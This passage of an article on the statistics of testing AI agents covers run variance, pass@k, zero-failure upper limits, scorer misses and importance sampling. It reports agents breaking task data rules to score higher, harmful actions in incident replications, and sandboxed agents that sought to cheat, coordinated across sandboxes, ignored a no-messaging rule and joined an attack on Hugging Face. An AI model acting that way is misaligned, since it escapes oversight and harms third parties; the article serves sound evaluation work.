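The developer can repair agent B by finding out what its problem scenarios have in common, or block those tasks until it does. Agent A has no such scenarios. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that agents with equal accuracy can differ in this way, and therefore recommends reporting how much the results for each task vary between runs. The difference also affects users. Someone who gives agent A the same task 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one failure, but trying again usually works. With agent B, 90% of such users never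 see a failure, and the rest see one every time.

Five runs are too few to find rare failures. If the agent fails in 5% of runs of a scenario, the chance of seeing no failure in five runs is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If all 40 wrong-target scenarios had this failure rate, about 31 would show no failures and 9 would show at least one. A developer who set out to repair those 9 would be responding to a difference produced by chance, and only about 2 of them would fail again in the next five runs.

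### Why more repeats stop helping

Repeating scenarios reduces only part of the uncertainty in a failure rate. Suppose the developer draws m scenarios at random and runs each k times, and let pᵢ be the probability that the agent fails in scenario i.

1. Within scenario i, the observed rate over k independent runs varies around pᵢ, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k.
2. The pᵢ also differ from one scenario to the next.
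3. The variance of one scenario's observed rate is the sum of both parts: the variance of the pᵢ plus the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k.
4. Averaging over m independent scenarios divides this sum by m.

The result is

variance of the overall rate = σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mk)

where σ_B² is the variance of the pᵢ between scenarios and σ_W² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these the data variance and the prediction variance. They add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate, and the share due to σ_B² is the intraclass correlation ρ from the design effect.

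More repeats reduce only the second term, so the variance can't fall below σ_B²/m. Agent A's σ_B² is zero, so rerunning an old scenario is as informative as running a new one. Repeats don't make the estimate for agent B more precise, because its σ_W² is zero.

Most agents fall between these extremes. For the wrong-target row, with a failure rate of 8% and an assumed ρ of 0.3, σ_B² is 0.022 and σ_W² is 0.052:

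| Scenarios (invented data) | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 4.3 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.9 points |

Running 200 scenarios once each is better than running the same 40 any number of times. Repeats help more in Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice then reduces the variance by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

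The floor applies to the failure rate for similar scenarios in general. For these particular 40, the first term disappears.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of 500 programming tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between full passes through the tasks. Because every pass used the same tasks, this spread can only come from variation within tasks. The within-task variance σ_W² is therefore about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, about half of the total variance, 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Averaging ten passes reduces the standard error from 1.5 to 0.5 points for these 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 points for similar tasks in general.

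The benefit may be even smaller on other tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by 23% at a correlation of 0.59 and by less than 3% at 0.95.

A developer with at least two runs per scenario can estimate both parts from the observed rates p̂ᵢ:

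σ_W² ≈ average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × k/(k − 1)

σ_B² ≈ variance of the p̂ᵢ − σ_W²/k

The subtraction is necessary because chance alone makes the observed rates differ between scenarios. If the 16 wrong-target failures came from four scenarios with four failures each, σ_W² is 0.020, σ_B² is 0.055 and ρ is about 0.7. If they came from 16 scenarios with one failure each, the estimate of σ_B² is slightly negative, so the data show no sign of differences between scenarios.

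### Success in one run or in all of them

Two measures summarise repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If sᵢ is the probability of success in scenario i, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − sᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of sᵢᵏ

The tester doesn't know sᵢ, but can record r runs of each scenario, with r at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one scenario are

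pass@k ≈ 1 − C(r − c, k)/C(r, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(r, k)

If four of five runs of a scenario succeed, every pair of runs includes a success, so pass@2 is 100%. Six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The tester then averages each metric over the scenarios.

For DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, the figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If the model had always solved the same tasks, both would have been 34.4%. In fact, the model nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves others, and solves many only some of the time. Calculating either measure from the pooled rate, which gives the 88% and 0.5%, is wrong because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard.

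The counterparts for failures are

failure in at least one of k runs = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

failure in all k runs = average of pᵢᵏ

Over five runs of a scenario, agent A has a 41% chance of failing at least once, and agent B has a 10% chance. The chance of failing all five runs is 0.001% for agent A and 10% for agent B.

If success means that no failure occurred, the probability of failure in at least one of k runs is 1 − pass^k, and the probability of failure in all k runs is 1 − pass@k. But benchmarks usually define success as completing the task. An agent that crashes at the login page fails the task but causes no harm, while one that pays the right invoice may also leak the customer list. A tester therefore can't convert a published pass^k into a rate of harmful failures without examining the individual runs.

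Pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it, such as a program that has to pass tests. When an agent's actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database, the user can't discard a failed run and keep a successful one, so the useful figure is the probability that at least one run fails.

### How much measured results vary

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent program and model (three programs with two models each) 52 times on the flight-delay task. They scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28–44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would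 take 39 to 113 runs of each.

In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%), the program broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores. If each run had the same 3.2% chance of breaking the rules, a team doing five runs would see no violation 85% of the time. A team that did get such a run might well choose it, because it would look like the best one. The study covers a single task, so the spread could be quite different on others.

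Results for individual scenarios can vary between runs even when the total score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a benchmark for coding agents five times with one model. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, 15 passed every time, 1 failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. These variations largely cancelled out in the overall score.

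Scores on a single task can vary greatly between runs. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* chose this task to illustrate the variability, so it isn't typical.

Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which repeated one configuration three times, sensibly presents its standard deviations as descriptions rather than confidence intervals. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 times the one observed in three runs. With ten runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with 52 runs it is 0.8 to 1.2 times.

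### Measuring consistency: Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues conducted the broadest study of how consistently agents behave. Its first version, from February 2026, covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

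They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* has four, for whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources.
- *Robustness* has three, for how well the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and rephrased instructions.
- *Predictability* has three, for how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
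- *Safety* has two, for how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Over 18 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in other runs. They took similar actions in each run but in varying order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most models handled tool errors well, but many did worse when instructions were rephrased. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

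In their February formula for outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues divided the variance of a task's outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, so that accurate and inaccurate models would be comparable. But when each run either succeeds or fails, the variance is itself p̂(1 − p̂), apart from a constant factor. Every task with mixed results therefore got the same low score, whether the agent succeeded in four of five runs or in three. The measure depended almost entirely on the share of tasks in which all five runs agreed.

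The latest version, which adds a fifteenth model, scores each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times or twice. The formula works as intended in one respect, because it gives the two invented agents different scores. With five runs per scenario, agent A scores 0.71 on average and agent B scores 1.

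It still has three weaknesses:

- Few runs make an agent look too consistent. With unlimited runs, agent A would score 0.64 instead of 0.71. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.
- The score depends on accuracy. An agent that fails at random in 1% of runs of every scenario scores 0.96, mainly because it rarely fails.
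- An agent that deletes the database every time scores 1, so the measure is useful only next to the failure rate.

The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula, which is one of several components of the overall score. The latest version still finds only small gains in reliability. The evidence is also limited because the researchers tested one harness per benchmark and used a language model to judge rule violations. They note that an agent set to a higher temperature may be less reliable than their results suggest.

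### Thirty reruns of 15 incidents

The main ROGUE-AI experiment had only three runs per condition, so Wang and colleagues chose 15 replications in advance and repeated each one 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. Some replications had more than one version, which brought the total to 1,110 runs.

| Replication | Harm in the main runs | Harm in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki edits without approval | 1 of 3 | 12 of 30 |
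| Balances sent from a multi-agent workspace | 3 of 3 | 20 of 30 |
| Statistics portal read outside the task | 2 of 3 | 21 of 30 |
| Tool description changed after approval | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 |
| Malicious skill installer | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 |
| Placeholders for cloud files copied, then the originals deleted | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 |
| Four others | 3 of 3 each | 30 of 30 each |
| Five others | None | None in 30 or 60 each |

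Every replication that had caused harm in the main runs caused harm again in the reruns, and the rest caused none. The controls caused no harm in 600 runs. By the formulas for σ_B² and σ_W², about three quarters of the variance in the reruns is between replications, so whether a run causes harm depends mostly on the situation rather than on chance.

Three runs were enough to distinguish replications that nearly always cause harm from those that rarely do, but they gave poor estimates for those in between. The workspace replication caused harm in all three main runs but in only 67% of the reruns. GPT-5.6-luna also caused harm in the main runs of the wiki replication, but at a true rate of 40%, there was a 22% chance that all three runs would end without harm and the model would look safe in that scenario.

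The five replications without harm may still have a low but nonzero harm rate. If the true rate were 5%, all 30 runs would be harmless 21% of the time. The 15 replications are the ones Wang and colleagues discuss by name, so the share with mixed results (6 of 15) may not hold for all 108.

### What repeats leave unknown

Repeating a scenario doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the test doesn't cover, or how a different model would behave. In the Replit scenario, GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, but other models often did. An update can also improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications in which at least four of the earlier models had. Wang and colleagues suggest rerunning the whole set before each release. A full run cost between $0.54 and $47 per model. Because a provider can change a hosted model without notice, rerunning a few scenarios at regular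 intervals and recording the dates is also worthwhile.

Repeating a test can't remove an error that affects every run alike, such as a scorer that misses half of the failures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averages out over more items, prompts and repeats, from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method. The only way to reduce those effects is to use several methods.

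Temporary shared causes are harder to notice. Suppose the model service behaves differently from day to day, which shifts the office agent's failure rate by a typical 3 percentage points. With σ_D² for the variance between days and d for the number of days, the variance of the overall rate gains a third term:

σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mk) + σ_D²/d

If the developer does all the runs on one day, the third term contributes 3 points to the standard error however many runs there are, and the developer can't detect this from the results. Spreading the same runs over ten days reduces the contribution to about 1 point and makes the day-to-day differences visible.

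### When runs influence each other: the Hugging Face incident

These formulas all assume that one run doesn't affect another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each in a supposedly isolated environment called a sandbox. METR later read the agents' messages and transcripts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of METR's findings, some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through OpenAI's internal package repository and noticed agents from other sandboxes there. One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

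For estimating how often such an attack occurs, the incident is closer to one trial than to 1,200. Many of the 700 agents that joined may have done so only because others had, and there might have been no attack if the first agent hadn't opened the board. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a failure rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 61%, but calculating the interval this way treats the agents as independent trials.

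Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half of them couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When the configuration listed a message board, all 35 looked at others' posts, and 11 asked for their missing key, the earliest about a minute into the experiment. When the configuration listed a read-only file server instead, none of 70 agents posted.

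Wang and colleagues calculate a probability of only 0.0003 that chance alone would produce such a large difference, but they treat all 140 agents as independent. Since the agents read each other's posts, one early request could have prompted several of the other ten. A sounder test would count each group of 70 as one trial and repeat the experiment with many groups. The difference is still good evidence that the board mattered, because agents can't copy each other's requests without a place to post them.

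Forbidding agents to message each other didn't restore independence. In a further experiment with this rule, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping shared services out of the sandboxes. Runs at different times can also influence each other, as when agents in AISI's exercise used GitHub accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A tester can prevent this by starting each run with new accounts and an empty environment, and can check the logs for contact between runs. If there was contact, all the runs it connects should count as a single trial.

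## How low a failure rate a test without failures can establish

The office agent never paid a wrong recipient in 60 runs, but an agent that occasionally does so could also get through 60 runs without a failure. This is more likely the lower its true failure rate is, so a test without failures can rule out high failure rates but not low ones.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent.

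1. One trial ends without a failure with probability 1 − p.
2. All n trials end without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for p gives

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An approximation is easier to remember. Taking natural logarithms in step 3 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

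95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) repeat an example from that article in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast medium used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new one causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on the new medium's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

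| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Failures in a million similar runs at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% | 181,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 48,700 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column shows what the limit would mean in use. If a developer sees no failures in 3,000 runs, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at the 5% level is about 1,000 failures in a million similar runs. This limit isn't a forecast, since the result is also compatible with no failures at all.

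Cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The calculation assumes the trials are independent, so when runs share scenarios, the limit is higher than the table shows.

### Why 0 of 15 has three upper limits

In the matched control of the Replit scenario, the records survived in all 15 runs. Depending on the convention, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 18.1%, 20.4% or 21.8%.

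The lowest figure is the one-sided exact limit from the table. The highest is the upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side, giving 1 − 0.025^(1/15) = 21.8%. When there are no failures, the lower limit is 0%, and the true rate can't be below that, so the allowance for the lower side is unused and the interval is wider than necessary.

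The Wilson interval gives 20.4%. With no failures, its formula simplifies to

z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/(15 + 3.84) = 20.4%

The Wilson upper limit of 20.4% for 15 runs without a failure is an approximation. An agent with that true failure rate would complete 15 runs without a failure 3.3% of the time. This probability is 5% at the one-sided exact limit and 2.5% at the two-sided exact limit, so the Wilson limit falls between them. With many trials, the Wilson limit becomes the highest of the three, approaching 3.84/n, where n is the number of trials, while the two-sided exact limit approaches 3.69/n and the one-sided exact limit approaches 3.00/n.

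The one-sided limit is the natural choice when the only concern is how high the failure rate could be, but the developer should choose it before the test. If the developer uses a one-sided limit after zero failures and a two-sided interval otherwise, the reported range can miss the true rate up to 7.5% of the time. Some software offers a one-sided Wilson limit, which is 15.3% for 0 failures in 15 runs. That is too low, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 15 runs about 8% of the time.

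These differences are small compared with the error of giving no limit at all. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), medical studies without adverse events often omitted the limit because the usual approximate formulas don't work for a count of zero.

### Planning a test that should end without failures

The same formula gives the number of trials a claim requires. Establishing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a failure. Kaur gives 2,995 trials for 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%.

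An agent's true failure rate has to be much lower than the target for the agent to have a good chance of passing such a test. If the target is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of no failures in 2,995 runs is only 22%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The developer can give an agent that is better than the target a higher chance of passing by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. One failure in about 4,740 runs, or two in about 6,300, also gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1%.

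The developer can't keep repeating the test until it produces no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, each set of 2,995 runs has a 5% chance of producing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten sets does so is 40%. A report that described only a set without failures would be misleading even though its arithmetic was correct.

A similar problem arises when the developer changes the agent after each failure and starts again. Restarting the count is right because the old runs no longer describe the new agent, but the changes may not have made it more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long period of use without a failure. The developer should report how many versions it tested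 before the one that passed.

### Failures that the scorer misses

So far, the calculation assumes that the scorer notices every failure. Suppose instead that it catches each failure with probability s, independently of the others. A trial then produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, and the limit applies to that product. Dividing by s gives the limit on the true rate:

95% upper limit = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s

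| Share of failures caught (invented data) | Limit after 0 of 60 | Limit after 0 of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 5.4% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 49% | 1.0% |
| 1% | No limit below 100% | 10% |

A scorer that relied on Gemini 3.5 Flash's final messages in ROGUE-AI would have caught at most 43% of the harmful runs. With that scorer, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 runs without a recorded failure would be at least 0.23%.

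The tester can estimate s with positive controls for the scorer, but that estimate is uncertain too, because a scorer that catches 20 of 20 planted failures could still miss others. To allow for both uncertainties, the tester can split the 5% error equally between them. The lower limit on s is then 83%, the upper limit on the rate of recorded failures is 0.123% for 3,000 runs, and the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.123%/0.83, or about 0.15%.

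This correction works only if the planted failures resemble the ones the agent would produce. A scorer that checks files but not sent mail will miss every customer list leaked by email, however well it detects deleted files. Clean runs then put no upper bound on the rate of such leaks, however many runs there are, and the report should restrict its claim to failures the scorer can detect.

### Bayesian answers to a count of zero

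As with other counts, a tester who wants to say how probable a low failure rate is needs a prior distribution.

The oldest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next one also succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*. For the payment row, it gives a 1/62 chance, or 1.6%, that the next run fails. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near 0% and 100%, the chance is 0.5/(n + 1), or 0.8% for the same row.

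To get the chance that the next m runs all succeed, the tester multiplies the successive probabilities. With a uniform prior the product is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. When m equals n, the result is about 50%. After 60 runs without a failure, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 60. With the Jeffreys prior, the corresponding formula is approximately √(n/(n + m)), which gives 71%.

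| Prior, after 0 of 60 | Next run fails | 95% upper limit | No failure in the next 60 runs | No failure in the next 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.6% | 4.8% | 50% | 9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8% | 3.1% | 71% | 30% |

With identical data, these two priors give answers that differ by a factor of two for the next run and more than three for the next 600, even though people often use them to keep the prior from influencing the result. A count of zero rules out high failure rates but can't distinguish between very low ones, so the prior determines how much weight the very low rates get.

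Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative in this situation. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both imply a 50% chance, before the test, that the contrast medium harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe. They recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. For the contrast medium, they assume an average risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old medium, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, and they fit a Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution to these judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

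That sixteenfold improvement comes almost entirely from the prior, and part of it comes from the prior's lower end, which nobody chose. The prior was fitted to two reasonable judgements about the average and the upper end of the risk, and the shape of the Beta distribution determined the rest. Because its first parameter is so small, the distribution puts much of its probability close to zero, which implies an even chance that the risk is below about one in 700 million. A developer who uses an informative prior for an agent should check what it implies about very low rates, and show the result under at least one other prior.

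Winkler and colleagues argue more persuasively that the upper limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 0.023%. If the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, Bayes' rule then gives a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill. Using the average of their posterior distribution instead, one false positive in 14,000, gives 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate looked cautious, but it made the illness seem less likely. Similarly, if a monitor watching an agent has never raised a false alarm, an operator who assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record could be too quick to dismiss the first alarm.

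### How strongly zero failures favours a safer agent

Sometimes the question is which of two descriptions fits the agent better. A developer may claim, for example, that an update has halved the failure rate. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the result is under each description. For n trials without a failure, it is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely at either rate, so it provides no evidence for one over the other. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate.

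In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, of the research arm of the security company APIsec, applied this to a benchmark of 520 prompts:

| Rates compared | Chance of no failures at the higher rate | Chance of no failures at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |

Suppose the two rates seemed equally likely before the test. A test without failures reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7% in the first comparison, but only to 44% in the second. Both comparisons have the same number of trials and the same claimed improvement, but the failure rates in the second are low enough that either agent would probably pass, so passing is only weak evidence of which one the developer has.

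Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If an unsafe agent would fail often, a test without failures is strong evidence of safety, and the first row of the table supports this. The arithmetic is also easy to check, so Kaur's employer shouldn't affect how much anyone trusts it.

In the first row, however, a result without failures has only a 7.4% chance even at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio compares only the two rates the tester chose. The true rate may be well below both, or the scorer may have missed failures, so a developer should check the scorer before accepting the result.

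Kaur also claims, correctly, that above a certain failure rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If 520 trials are used to compare one failure rate with half that rate, this is true when the higher rate is above 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the safer agent, because an agent with the higher rate would fail more than once on average (about five times at a rate of 1%). A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

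How small the ratio needs to be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe agent than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and both descriptions were equally plausible at the start, release makes sense only when the ratio is 0.01 or lower. Kaur calculates that reaching this ratio takes 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

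### What very low rates cost

Engineers in other fields faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement often quoted for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

For failures over time, the Bayesian calculation has the same form as for runs. If an observer with no prior knowledge has seen a program work for some number of hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of working for as many more. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. Establishing a 95% upper limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three times as long.

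Strong prior beliefs can't easily make up for too little testing. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the requirement is a median of a million hours to the first failure, but the tester can run the system for only a thousand hours. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the tester essentially has to believe it does before starting, so the test contributes almost nothing. They also considered other evidence, such as the developer's record on earlier products and formal proofs about the design. Such evidence adds some confidence, but in 1993 they found no combination that could establish reliability this high for complex software.

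Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered testing many copies of a system at once. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Their 1993 paper, *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, also concluded that statistical testing is an infeasible way to quantify the reliability of such software.

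Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to establish that its death rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test driving alone can't establish this before the cars go on sale. They put the distance needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the kind of harm and the comparison, which would take existing test fleets tens or hundreds of years.

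Agents are easier to test than aircraft or cars because a developer can run thousands of copies in simulated offices overnight. If a run cost 10 cents, the three million runs needed to establish a limit of one failure in a million would cost $300,000, which a large company could afford. A limit of one in a billion would cost $300 million. Creating the scenarios is harder than paying for the first test, since three million independent trials need close to three million different scenarios, and someone has to make sure that these resemble real invoices.

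A developer can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Suppose an agent attempts a wrong payment in 0.1% of runs, and a separate checker misses 0.1% of wrong payments. The developer could establish each rate with about 3,000 trials, and the product is one in a million. That product assumes the checker is no more likely to miss the payments this agent gets wrong than any other wrong payments. If a blurred scan causes both to fail, the combined rate could be as high as 0.1%.

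Butler and Finelli worked through the same assumption for three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version independently fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a system failure in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing by experiment that the versions are independent enough would require measuring how often they fail together, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

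### Importance sampling

Most runs in an ordinary test cover situations in which the agent almost never fails. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in use, then corrects for this when estimating the failure rate.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a customer's invoices comes from a supplier whose name closely resembles another's, and the developer suspects that nearly all wrong payments involve such invoices. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the agent would meet about two of them. The developer proceeds as follows, with invented numbers:

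1. Choose the mix for the test. Here half of the 2,000 runs have an invoice with a similar name and half have an ordinary one.
2. Give each run a weight, its share in use divided by its share in the test. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for similar names and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for ordinary invoices.
3. Run the test and count the failures. Suppose the agent fails in 50 of the 1,000 runs with similar names and in none of the others.
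4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs:

estimated failure rate = (50 × 0.002)/2,000 = 0.005%

Ordinary testing would need about a million runs to produce 50 failures at this rate. The saving depends on three assumptions.

The developer has to know how often dangerous situations occur in use. If similar names appear on 1 in 100 invoices instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

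The test must also include every kind of situation in which the agent can fail. If the developer had dropped invoices in foreign currencies from the test to make room for similar names, the estimate would rest on the untested assumption that the agent never fails on them.

A result without failures depends most on the assumption that the remaining situations are safe. The agent had no failures on 1,000 ordinary invoices, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate for them. Since ordinary invoices make up nearly all of the customer's work, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is also about 0.3%, sixty times the estimate of 0.005%. By comparison, 2,000 ordinary runs without a failure would have given an upper limit of only 0.15%. A single failure on an ordinary invoice would have raised the estimate to 0.105%. Importance sampling therefore gives a precise estimate of the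 danger the developer already suspects, but it can't establish a low overall rate without separate evidence about everything else.

A tester can apply the same idea to the model's random choice of words. The tester alters the model to make harmful actions more likely, runs it, and weights each run by the ratio of its text's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This requires access to both sets of probabilities. The estimate also becomes unstable in long runs, because each run's weight is the product of the ratios for its individual words. If the altered model doubles the probability of each of 20 words, the run's weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The weights can differ so much that one or two runs largely determine the estimate.

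### Extrapolating from the tail

A run either fails or doesn't, but the probability of failure can vary continuously from one situation to the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

They call the probability that one query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A query may produce a refusal almost every time and still have a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions. Asking it once will probably show nothing, but the 0.1% is informative, because among many more queries there may be some with a much higher probability. The method works in five steps:

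1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, for instance 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of this share to the score.
5. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to deployment, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

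The line has a simple consequence. Every time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its earlier value. If that continues, the forecasts are:

| Queries (invented data) | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
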